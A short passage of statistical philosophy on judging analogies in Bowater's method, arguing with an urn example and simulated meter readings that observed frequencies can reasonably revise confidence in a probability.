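If a method is only as good as its analogies, we need a way to tell good analogies from bad ones. Bowater relies on judgement rather than the method's record, in line with the earlier objections to performance checks. No frequency can then directly refute a judgement that an analogy is strong. Someone can insist that Stein's joint distribution feels like a known chance without contradicting any observation, even if its 95% statements about the sum of squares are always false.

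But frequencies can change how confident a reasonable person feels. Suppose the draw from the urn with seven red and three blue balls is repeated 1,000 times with the same assistant. The assistant smiles on 300 of the draws, and 270 of those balls are red. Before the experiment, it was reasonable to keep the probability at 0.7 after a smile because nobody knew what the smile meant. Afterwards, the person knows that the ball is red about 90% of the time when the assistant smiles, so 0.7 no longer resembles their confidence after a smile.

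Bowater's definitions allow this, because the selection rule permits all relevant methods of reasoning, which surely include counting past cases and simulating the meter's readings. If we simulate readings from a range of plausible voltages and find that the errors behind readings like ours do not follow N(0,1), we have learned how to interpret our reading.
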